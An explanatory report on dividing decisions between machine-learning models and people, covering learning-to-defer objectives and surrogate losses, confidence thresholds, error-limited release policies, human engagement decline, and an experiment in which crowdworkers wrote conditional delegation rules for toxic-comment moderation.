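# Conditional delegation and learned deferral: dividing decisions between machine-learning models and people

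## What does it mean for a model to decide some cases and leave the rest to people?

Many organisations use machine-learning models to work through large numbers of similar cases, such as comments to keep or remove, X-rays to read or claims to check. An organisation can let the model decide the cases where it trusts the model and have people decide the rest. Deferral is the system's decision to leave a case to a person (some papers call this AI delegation). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out the inappropriate content that is easy to detect and a team of moderators screens what remains.

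### Three arrangements for one queue

For example, a site might have a queue of 1,000 comments. It must keep or remove each one, and a decision is correct if it follows the site's rules.

The site could let the model decide all 1,000. No one would have to review them, but every mistake the model made would take effect. Models often do much worse on material that differs from their training data, which for a comment model may just mean comments from another community. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that they once ran their model on a Reddit forum to report toxic comments. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless ones.

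Alternatively, the model could advise a person on every comment by showing its prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and the person would make the decision. Lai and colleagues think this suits bail hearings, where a judge has to decide each case anyway. It helps much less with a comment queue, because someone still has to read all 1,000 comments.

In the third arrangement, the subject of this report, the model decides some comments (the automated cases) and leaves the others to a person (the deferred cases). Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides, so if it decides 800 of the 1,000, coverage is 80%. The deferral policy is the rule that determines which cases the model leaves to a person. An algorithm can learn this policy from data on the errors of both the model and the person (learning to defer), or people can write it before deployment (conditional delegation).

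Lai and colleagues tested written rules made of keywords, but their experiment differs from the usage here in two ways. They use "coverage" to mean how many toxic comments the rules catch. Their general design allows manual review of comments outside the rules, but nobody reviewed those comments in the experiment. They modelled this on volunteer moderators, who have little time and already ignore most of what their automatic filters do not flag.

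When a model gives advice, the model and a person each judge the case, and someone has to combine the two judgments. With deferral, as Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) put it in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, only one of the two parties produces the final judgment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of a quiz game that paired human experts with AI agents, makes a similar distinction between letting the AI answer before anyone has seen its answer and judging an answer it has already given. People need some idea of where the AI is good in general to make the first choice, but only need to assess one answer to make the second.

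*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared all three arrangements on one task, in which 2,000 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the designs that allowed automation, the model decided the statements on which it was fairly confident (a probability below about 0.4 or above about 0.68), and people decided the rest.

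| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the model's probability on screen | 72.3% |
| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| The model decides the confident cases, people the rest without case-by-case advice | 74.7% |
| The model decides the confident cases, people the rest with advice | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements worked best, though not by much. Once the model had decided the cases it was confident about, advice on the remaining ones added 0.2 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People with advice on every statement did slightly worse than the model alone, mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. People were still useful where the model was unsure. On statements that the model rated as even odds, they were right 62% of the time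 in the first stage of the study, while the model could do no better than chance.

### The arithmetic of a divided queue

The accuracy of the whole system is a weighted average:

team accuracy = (coverage × model accuracy on automated cases) + (deferred share × human accuracy on deferred cases)

Suppose the model decides 800 of the 1,000 comments and gets 97% of them right, while a person decides the other 200 and gets 80% right. Team accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.936, or 93.6%. The model makes 24 errors and the person makes 40. If the person's accuracy drops to 70%, the person makes 60 errors and team accuracy falls to 91.6%.

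So a ten-point drop in human accuracy lowers the team's accuracy by two points, because the person handles a fifth of the queue. At 50% coverage, the same drop would lower it by five points. The person makes most of the errors while handling a small part of the work, but this isn't evidence of carelessness if the policy sends them the hardest comments. Each accuracy in the formula is measured only on the cases that the model or the person handles. The model's 97% is its accuracy on the 800 comments it kept, and it would presumably do worse on the full queue.

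Mozannar and Sontag write the same quantity in terms of errors. Their system loss adds up the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it defers, and they train the model to make that sum small. They need only samples of the expert's decisions for this. In their notation, the expert's chance of being right depends on the case itself, not on what the system does with the other cases.

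Most work on learning to defer makes the strong assumption that the expert's reliability is fixed, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Agarwal and colleagues make a related criticism and estimate the size of the error for a policy in which the model decides only the statements it rates as probably true and people decide the rest. Human accuracy on the rest is 61.2% when estimated from people who judged every kind of statement. The predicted accuracy rises to 65.3% after allowing for people adjusting to a queue with fewer true statements, so the fixed figure is too pessimistic. In the comment example, the concern is that a fixed figure would be too optimistic, but in both cases the person's accuracy depends partly on the policy.

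### When the team beats both of its members

Researchers speak of complementary performance, or synergy, when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Campagner and colleagues require the final decisions to be right more often than both the model's and the person's. Beating only the person is a weaker result, because using the model for every case could then do better still.

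Whether the comment team passes this test depends on how accurate the model would have been on the 200 deferred comments and how accurate the person would have been on all 1,000, neither of which is in the formula. If the model would have got 65% of the deferred comments right, it would score 90.6% on the full queue by itself. If the person would get 90% right on the 800 comments that the model now decides and 80% on the rest, the person alone would score 88%. The team's 93.6% beats both, and the team would still beat both if the person's accuracy on the deferred comments fell to 70%. If it fell below 65%, the person would do worse on those comments than the model, and the site would be more accurate using the model alone.

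In experiments, people working with AI usually don't outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experimenters had also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = -0.35). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found a smaller shortfall for mostly older systems (g = -0.23).

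Both analyses give some support for deferral. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better, and a good deferral policy tries to give people the cases where they are better. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without. I would not rely much on this second finding, because it is exploratory and because dividing a task into sub-tasks is different from assigning whole cases to either a person or a model.

 

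People also add less accuracy when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026 that got 86.4% of the statements right on its own with web access. Using the human accuracy they had measured in 2024, they predict that the best division would still leave 13.9% of statements to people but would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than the model alone.

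### Why engagement is in doubt

The drop from 80% to 70% in the example is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect something like it, because people tend to get worse at their part of a job when a machine takes over most of it. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. People do both badly after long stretches of watching a reliable machine. Their attention drifts, they lose track of what the system is doing, they miss its failures, and they struggle when they suddenly have to act. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

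*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US nuclear regulator, uses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, as an example of automation handing control to people without warning. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. According to the accident investigators, the crew probably never understood that they had only lost their airspeed readings.

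Deferral could avoid this problem. The moderator in the example makes 200 decisions herself instead of watching the model, so taking over from it is ordinary work rather than a rare emergency. An older remedy was to automate each task only partly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this as a way to keep operators involved. Deferral instead keeps people involved by dividing up the comments, with each one decided entirely by the model or entirely by a person.

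Nobody checks the 800 automated comments, so the model's 24 errors stand unless the site audits them separately. The moderator also gets only the cases the model leaves. O'Hara and Higgins criticise designers who automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which may not suit human abilities. A deferral policy can choose the person's cases more carefully because it can take the person's own errors into account, but the resulting mix may still be unusual. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) imagines an airport screener who receives only scans of suspicious but harmless pointed objects. Such a screener could easily learn to approve everything.

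### What counts as engagement

Engagement here means the attention and effort a person gives to a case. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they measure things that should correlate with it.

Accuracy is the most obvious measure of how much effort people put into the deferred cases, and the only one that enters the team formula. But accuracy also depends on how hard the cases are, so a moderator who gets 80% of the deferred comments right could be concentrating fully. Time is another measure. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how many seconds participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked a search link, and whether they reported using an outside source.

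A single accuracy score doesn't show which kinds of errors people make. Two moderators may both get 160 of the 200 deferred comments right, while one removes 40 harmless comments and the other lets 40 abusive ones through. Checking for missed cases matters most when the cases to catch are rare. If only 10 of the 200 comments are abusive, a moderator who approves everything without reading scores 95% and misses all ten. Finally, researchers can ask people how confident they are in their decisions.

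These measures often conflict. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the model's probability put in about a tenth less effort than people who did not, but were more accurate (72.3% against 68.9%). They spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated as even odds, which may be a sensible use of time. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

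Attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to weed out careless participants, can also miss a decline. Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the official checks while labelling a standard set of small images, but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. There may not be a single underlying quantity to measure, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that people's eye movements differ between disengaging from a supervisory task and becoming less vigilant at it.

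## How does a system learn which cases to defer?

The simplest deferral policies use only the model's own confidence. More complex methods also estimate how well the person would do on the same case. Some train the model and the policy together, so that training can focus the model on cases where people do poorly.

### Abstaining at a fixed price

Researchers studied models that can abstain long before they asked who would decide the cases a model declined. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one, and a fixed amount c for abstaining. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer carries an average penalty of 1 − p, while abstaining always carries a penalty of c. The average penalty is therefore lowest if the model abstains whenever p is at or below 1 − c. C. K. Chow published this result, known as Chow's rule, in 1970.

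With c = 0.2, a comment filter decides only when one answer has a probability above 80%. It removes a comment with a 90% chance of being abusive, keeps one with a 5% chance, and abstains on one with a 60% chance. If c were above 0.5, the filter would never abstain, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

The rule uses true probabilities, which deep neural networks often estimate badly, but the decision depends only on which side of a threshold a probability falls. With c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. They therefore train classifiers to learn only which side of a threshold a case falls on. A keep-or-remove decision needs two classifiers, one that tests whether the chance of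 abuse is above 20% and one that tests whether it is above 80%. The system abstains when they disagree.

### Setting a confidence threshold

An organisation may not know what abstaining costs, but it usually knows how many cases its staff can handle, and it can use that number to set the threshold for selective prediction. If the site's staff can review 200 of its 1,000 comments, it sets the threshold so that the model's confidence is above it for the other 800. Alternatively, it can fix the accuracy it requires and choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage at that accuracy.

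How well this works depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures this separation against an ideal ranking, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. In the comment example, the model alone would get 906 of the 1,000 comments right. With an ideal ranking, all 800 automated comments would be among those 906, for an accuracy of 100%. The actual accuracy was 97%, three points short of the ideal at 80% coverage.

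Calibration, which adjusts the scores to match real frequencies, may not help with this. If it keeps the comments in the same order, the same 800 end up above the threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes this point and adds that some common calibration methods make the ranking worse. Calibration matters more for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with c, the penalty for deferring. At c = 0.2, a model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time would decide cases that it should defer.

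A confidence threshold also doesn't account for how well the person would judge the case. A comment that is hard for the model to classify may also be hard for the moderator, and deferring it would then use her time for little gain.

### Predicting who will be wrong

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) estimated how likely doctors and a model each were to make an error on each case. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. One neural network graded the photographs. The researchers then trained two smaller networks, one to predict whether doctors would get a photograph wrong and one to predict whether the grading network would. They scored each photograph by subtracting the model's estimated risk of error from the doctors', then assigned the highest-scoring photographs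 to the model and the rest to doctors.

Doctors working alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs, and the model alone on about 4%. The best division of photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were less likely to err than the model on only about 5% of photographs.

Better matching accounts for only part of the gain. Raghu and colleagues also kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so if the model took half of the photographs, each remaining one could have two readings instead of one. The researchers drew the extra readings from grades that doctors had already given, rather than having doctors work through a smaller set of photographs.

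The researchers also tried ranking photographs by the grading network's uncertainty alone. This beat both the doctors and the model, but by less than the two error predictors did. It picked out a group on which the model made no errors, containing 35% of the photographs, compared with 44% for the two error predictors together. A hospital that minded machine errors much more than human ones might still want to automate such a group. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for these groups by looking at the errors, so a hospital would need to check them on fresh data.

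The doctors and the model together did much better when Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by the true difference in error rates instead of the predicted difference, so the predictions could be improved. The network that predicted human error was trained on whether doctors disagreed with each other, which is a likely weakness because doctors can agree and still be wrong.

### The learning-to-defer objective

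Learning to defer puts the comparison between model and person into the training objective. The system loss of Mozannar and Sontag can also include a cost for each deferral:

average loss = share of cases the model keeps and gets wrong + share it defers and the person gets wrong + (c × deferred share)

The cost c expresses the person's time in units of errors. If c = 0.05, the site would accept 20 extra reviews to prevent one mistake. The comment team makes 64 errors in 1,000 comments and defers 200, so its average loss is 0.064 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.074. The model alone makes 94 errors and defers nothing, so its average loss is 0.094.

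The best policy follows from looking at one case at a time. If the model decides, the expected loss is one minus the model's chance of being right. If the person decides, it is one minus the person's chance of being right, plus c. Deferring is better when

person's chance of being right − c > model's chance of being right

For example, a model might have a 60% chance of correctly judging a comment that repeats an in-joke between regular users, while a moderator who knows the forum has an 85% chance. With c = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.40 if the model decides and 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 if the moderator does, so the system should defer. The table compares this comment with two others.

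| Comment | Model's chance of being right | Moderator's chance of being right | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the moderator decides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-joke between regulars | 60% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Defer |
| Quarrel in unfamiliar slang | 60% | 62% | 0.40 | 0.43 | Automate |
| Veiled threat that refers to an earlier thread | 90% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.07 | Defer |

A system with a confidence threshold of 80% would assign two of these cases wrongly. It would defer the quarrel, where the moderator is hardly better than the model, and automate the veiled threat, where she is right almost every time because she remembers the earlier thread. Mozannar and Sontag stress that an expert may have information that the model never receives.

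If the person were always right and each deferral carried a fixed penalty c, the inequality would reduce to Chow's rule, which is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − c.

The choice of c matters a great deal when the person is much better than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained deferring systems on synthetic data and found that when c was below 0.05, the system left every final decision to the simulated person. They regard this as over-reliance, but some of it follows from the objective. At c = 0.04, a perfect person should get every case on which the model is less than 96% sure, and the objective doesn't limit how many cases the person can receive.

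### Should the model know about the person while it trains?

In practice, nobody knows the two chances in the inequality. One option is to estimate each separately and compare the estimates, much as Raghu and colleagues did. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this leads to the best policy if both estimates are good enough. But they object that the model is then trained as if it had to decide every case, which a small model, or one with little data, can't do well.

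Suppose most of a site's comments are about gaming, where the moderators are excellent, and the rest are about cooking, where they are not. Training a simple model on its own will mostly fit it to the gaming comments, because there are more of them, and it might end up mediocre at both. If the training also takes the moderators into account, the model can leave the gaming comments to them and become good at judging the cooking comments.

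### Training with "defer" as an extra class

Training a neural network directly on the learning-to-defer objective is impractical. Networks learn by adjusting their weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The objective counts errors, and a small change to the weights usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction to adjust them. When a decision does change, the count jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that replaces the count.

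Mozannar and Sontag built theirs from the standard loss for classification, cross-entropy. An ordinary classifier gives each possible answer a positive share, and the shares add up to one. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the share on the right answer, so it falls as that share rises. They added "defer" to the list of possible answers and changed the loss to

loss = −log(share on the right answer) − log(share on "defer"), with the second term included only if the person judged the case correctly

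Suppose the model's shares for a comment are 0.5 for "keep", 0.2 for "remove" and 0.3 for "defer", and the right answer is "remove". If the moderator got this comment wrong, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and training raises the share on "remove" and lowers the other two. If she got it right, the loss also includes −log 0.3 = 1.20, for a total of 2.81, and training raises both "remove" and "defer".

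Over many similar comments these pushes balance out. At the minimum of the loss, the share on each answer is proportional to its probability, and the share on "defer" is proportional to the person's chance of being right. Suppose the in-joke's two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the moderator has a 0.85 chance of being right. These numbers add up to 1.85, so the shares are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers, as it should when deferral carries no extra penalty. Dividing by 1.85 keeps the three numbers in the same order, so the system always makes the same choice as the best policy. For other penalties, Mozannar and Sontag give a more general loss that weights each option by how far its penalty is below the largest one.

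The loss depends only on whether the person erred, not on which wrong answer they gave. This makes it easier to fill gaps in the data. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag had crowd workers' labels for only a small part of a set of images, so they trained another model to predict which images those workers would mislabel and used its predictions for the rest.

Joint training helped most when data or model capacity was limited. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate estimates. On 200 artificial datasets with very simple models, it was ahead by an average of 6.4 points, but only when the loss was set to ignore the right answer on every case the expert had judged correctly. With the ordinary settings, joint training only matched the separate estimates.

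Joint training made little difference on the task closest to content moderation. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and simulated an expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. Joint training scored 92.9%, separate estimates scored 92.4%, and a policy that used the expert's true error rates scored 93.2%.

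The same experiment shows that dividing decisions between a classifier and an expert can be less fair than using either alone. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.45 when tweets were assigned to the classifier or the expert using separate confidence estimates. The objective measures average accuracy, which wouldn't reveal this gap.

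### What consistency guarantees

Minimising a surrogate loss is only useful if it also leads to good deferral decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate loss as consistent if, whenever its average approaches the lowest possible value, the true loss of the resulting decisions approaches its own minimum. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, and it was the first such loss for deferral with more than two classes.

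This guarantee holds in the limit, and it assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best policy and training that finds the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency may not guarantee much when the available models can't represent that policy. The guarantee also does not establish whether the person's past decisions reliably predict how they will judge the deferred cases.

### What later losses repaired

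The 2020 loss could give impossible probabilities. At its minimum, the share on "defer" equals a/(1 + a), where a is the person's chance of being right, so dividing the share on "defer" by the total share on the other options gives a. But nothing during training stops the share on "defer" from reaching 0.6, which gives 0.6/0.4, or a 150% chance of being right. The system may still make the right choice, but the site can't use such a figure to decide which deferrals are worth paying for. To avoid this, Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared list with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each answer and for the person. Cao and colleagues later kept the answers' probabilities adding up to one and gave the person a separate estimate between zero and one.

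Another weakness arose when training was limited to one type of model. Some model of that type might be able to work with the person without any errors. A surrogate loss is realizable-consistent if, in that case, minimising it over models of that type is sure to produce an error-free team. Ordinary consistency doesn't ensure this, because it allows training to search over every possible model. Mozannar and other researchers showed in 2023 that the earlier losses weren't realizable-consistent. They proposed one that was, but left open whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. A 2024 paper settled that question for a single expert with a family of losses that had both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to several experts, proving realizable consistency for a family of losses and ordinary consistency for one member of it.

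A system with several experts has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to defer. The obvious extension of the 2020 loss adds a term for every expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives too much weight to cases that many experts get right. If six of eight experts judge a case correctly, it gets seven times its normal weight in training. These cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the borderline cases where the choice between model and person matters most.

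PiCCE, a method from earlier in 2026, avoids the extra weight by rewarding only the correct expert with the highest current score. But it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert who starts slightly behind can fall further behind with every step, even if that expert is the only one who can handle a rare type of case. In a synthetic test of this problem, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that the specialist and other experts could all judge correctly.

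Montreuil and colleagues use one output for the probabilities of the answers and a separate output for each expert's chance of being right, so one expert's estimate can rise without lowering the others. They train the answer output with ordinary cross-entropy and each expert output to predict whether that expert will be right. The model defers if the highest expert estimate exceeds the probability of the most likely answer. In the same test, it chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

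They also compared six losses on a standard set of small images, with pools of 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. Only their loss did better at every pool size than a classifier that never defers, by about one percentage point (91.9% against 90.8% with 32 experts). Accuracy with Cao and colleagues' loss fell from 86.0% with 8 experts to 78.3% with 32. Another loss was hard to train with, even though Mao and colleagues had proved that it has both kinds of consistency. It reached only 70.3%, and the classifier it trained was right about a tenth of the time, which is chance level with ten classes.

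The new loss has its own guarantee, which limits how far the team's error rate can be from the best possible one. The limit doesn't get worse as experts are added, as long as each keeps the same weight in the loss. But it is loose, because even under favourable settings, a surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum only ensures a team error rate within about 28 percentage points of the best.

In some ways this returns to Raghu and colleagues' method, since the system again estimates the two chances separately and compares them. Mozannar and Sontag's objection seems to apply again. In the new loss, the experts' answers don't directly influence what the classifier's output learns, so a small model has less opportunity to specialise in the cases where people are weak. The results suggest that stable training matters more than specialisation on these benchmarks, but they don't rule out that a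 small model would gain from joint training.

### Limiting the error rate among automated answers

An organisation may care less about the best average performance than about a firm limit on mistakes that no one will review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to set such a limit for systems in which one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer and the second scores it again. A release policy consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score, and a person does the task if no answer reaches it within the allowed rounds.

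The scores alone can't show whether a policy is safe, because the scoring model may give wrong answers high scores. Before deployment, Cho and Sun run the system on pilot tasks, choosing the minimum score for each task at random from a short list. Experts judge the answers that meet the minimum. Cho and Sun then count how many answers each candidate policy released and how many of those were wrong.

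A statistical test then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the policy's true error rate were at the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and experts find one error in 100 released answers. A policy with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about 3.7% of the time. That might be convincing if there were only one policy to test, but three minimum scores and up to ten rounds give 30 policies, and one could easily pass by luck. Cho and Sun correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. In their set-up, 88 released answers with no errors would be enough to approve a policy that allows all ten rounds. The method picks the approved policy with the highest estimated coverage. If it approves none, people handle every case.

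The whole procedure guarantees an error limit at a chosen level of confidence. With a 5% limit and 90% confidence, it has at most a 10% chance of selecting a policy whose true error rate is above 5%.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports. Even after ten rounds, 11% of the answers were wrong, so releasing everything would have broken the 5% limit. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no policy in 27 of 30 trials, and average coverage was 2.5%. With 5,000 evaluations, coverage rose to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that release an answer after three or five high scores in a row either broke the 5% limit, with coverage of 77% to 87%, or met it and automated at most 1.3% of questions.

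The evaluations take a lot of expert time. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, 5,000 evaluations save time overall only after about 20,700 further questions. Policies with error rates just below the limit need the most evaluations. In a simulation with a 10% limit, 600 evaluations were usually enough when the true error rate was five points below the limit, but it took 16,300 when it was one point below. No other method could avoid this pattern, because Cho and Sun proved that the number of evaluations has to grow with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit.

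The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The pilot tasks must be independent of each other and come from the same distribution as later ones, so a new type of question could invalidate the guarantee. Neither AI model may change after the pilot, even through a routine upgrade. The experts' judgments define what counts as an error, so a mistake that experts would miss doesn't count. The case study didn't test this assumption with working experts, because its labels came from an automatic grader that the researchers corrected against the original reports. The limit applies to the average error rate over all released answers, so some types of question could have a much higher rate.

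Cho and Sun's method controls only one part of the learning-to-defer objective. It doesn't estimate how well people do the tasks the system leaves to them, or check that people do those tasks better than the AI would.

### The fixed-human premise

Standard learning-to-defer methods do estimate this, but they also assume, as mentioned earlier, that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on the deferral policy. Pugnana and colleagues, for example, describe the human expert as a "given and non-trainable predictor". Under this assumption, a moderator can be 85% accurate on in-jokes and 62% accurate on slang, but each figure must stay the same whether the system defers 200 comments or 900, and regardless of what the other deferred comments are like.

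It is convenient to assume that deferring one comment doesn't change how well the moderator judges the next. Researchers can then work out the results of any policy from decisions that people made before the policy existed. The assumption also makes the best policy simple, because the system can choose the better option for each comment separately.

Raghu and colleagues let human error depend on how much effort people spend on a case, so handing some cases to the model can improve decisions on the rest. For a given amount of effort, though, a doctor's error rate on a photograph doesn't depend on which other photographs the doctor has to read. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, note that clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. Their method keeps learning after deployment and allows experts' availability and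 accuracy to change over time. But their theory treats these changes as fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a person who becomes less accurate because of the cases the system has sent them. Montreuil and colleagues leave changing experts and human trust to future work.

If the premise is wrong, a policy can be optimal on its training data and still make bad choices in use. Suppose the moderator was 85% accurate on in-jokes when she read the whole queue, but is 60% accurate now that she reads only deferred comments. Deferring an in-joke now has an expected loss of 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, while the expected loss from letting the model decide is still 0.40. The policy should have stopped deferring these comments when her accuracy fell below 65%, but it continues because it learned from her old decisions. The site could retrain it on her new decisions, but those would cover only comments that the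 old policy deferred, and the new policy would change her queue again.

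## Can people choose well which cases to hand to a model?

A learned policy depends on records of how people have decided cases, which may be scarce or out of date. People can instead choose the model's cases themselves, either by writing rules before the model is used or by looking at each case and deciding whether to hand it over.

When people choose which cases to hand to a model, they can use information that only they have. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a learned policy has to choose between the model and the person without seeing that information. A moderator who remembers an earlier thread, for example, could judge a related veiled threat herself instead of handing it to the model. But this only helps if people can tell where they are better than the model.

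### Adding a model to a keyword rule

Reddit's volunteer moderators already write rules for a tool called AutoModerator. A typical rule reports or removes every comment that contains a certain word, regardless of context. Some rules even match the same letters inside a longer word. In the moderation logs that *The Gray Area* (2026) examined, AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Another filter removed a comment whose author admitted to scrolling "like an idiot". Human moderators later disputed some keyword removals, but rarely ones like that of the "idiot" comment.

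Conditional delegation, as Lai and colleagues tested it, adds a model to the rule. If a comment contains a given word and the model classifies it as toxic, the model is trusted and the comment is reported. The table shows the difference by applying both kinds of rule, using the word "you", to three invented comments.

| Comment | Model's verdict | AutoModerator rule for "you" | Conditional delegation rule for "you" |
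|---|---|---|---|
| "You are pathetic" | Toxic | Report | Report |
| "Thank you for fixing the link" | Harmless | Report | Leave |
| "What a pathetic edit" | Toxic | Leave | Leave |

The word "you" is useless as an AutoModerator rule because it would report a large share of all comments. But it was one of the most productive conditional delegation rules anyone wrote for the Wikipedia comments, because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word. The third comment stays up under both rules. The model classifies it as toxic, but no one has said the model can be trusted on comments like it.

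The added condition helps only if the model does more than detect the word itself. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) took 60 classifiers trained to imitate moderation in Reddit communities and tested them on 50 artificial comments that mentioned a "mod" (a moderator) without criticising anyone. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50. The paper's interpretation, which may be right, is that those communities remove almost any talk about moderators. Even so, a conditional delegation rule for "mod" that used one of those classifiers would behave much like an AutoModerator keyword rule.

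### An experiment in writing rules

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules and dropped six who did badly on practice questions. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments from the same collection as the model's training data, and the other half with Reddit comments, on which the model was much weaker. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that it flags, was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit. Participants did not see these scores because the researchers wanted to imitate moderators who receive a ready-made model and have to find out where it works.

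Raising the confidence threshold did little to make the model reliable on Reddit. Even when it flagged only comments it scored above 0.93 for toxicity, just 58% of those comments were toxic.

Participants searched for a word, read comments that contained it, and added the word as a rule if they liked what they saw. There were four versions of the interface:

- The manual version showed no information from the model. Its rules reported every match, as AutoModerator does.
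- The second version showed the model's verdict on each comment.
- The third also highlighted the words behind each toxic verdict (local explanations). The model first picked out some words and then judged the comment from those words alone, so the highlights were what it had actually used.
- The fourth also listed the 15 words that the model relied on most often in that set of comments (global explanations).

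Thirty people used each version with each set of comments. They had to write at least ten rules, and most wrote only slightly more. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, so they had a reason to look for words that were both common and reliable.

### How the researchers scored a set of rules

The main measure, union precision, treats all of a participant's rules as one filter:

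union precision = toxic comments that contain any rule word and that the model flags ÷ all comments that contain any rule word and that the model flags

The formula for the manual version leaves out the model's flag. Lai and colleagues also calculated average precision by scoring each rule separately and taking the mean.

Average precision and union precision can differ a lot. Suppose a participant writes two rules that never match the same comment. The model reports 100 comments under the first rule, of which 90 are toxic, and 900 under the second, of which 450 are toxic. The rules' precisions are 90% and 50%, so average precision is 70%. Together, the rules produce 1,000 reports, of which 540 are of toxic comments, so union precision is only 54%. A common but unreliable word lowers union precision far more than it lowers average precision.

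Neither measure counts the toxic comments that the rules miss, so a participant could get a high union precision with rules that catch almost nothing. The bonus comes closer to measuring coverage, which in this experiment means toxic comments caught.

### Where the rules helped

On both sets of comments, the model's reports were more precise with people's rules than without them. Whether the combination also beat manual rules depended on how good the model was.

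| Union precision of conditional delegation | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the model alone | Higher | Higher |
| Compared with manual rules | Higher in all three versions | Not higher in any version, and lower with global explanations |

In the Wikipedia result, the combination had higher precision than both the model alone and the manual rules, which Lai and colleagues describe as complementary performance. Higher precision is a narrower achievement than being right more often overall. A conditional delegation rule can only report comments that the model has already flagged, so it can never catch a toxic comment that the model alone would have missed. It raises precision by discarding some of the model's reports, and some of those will be correct.

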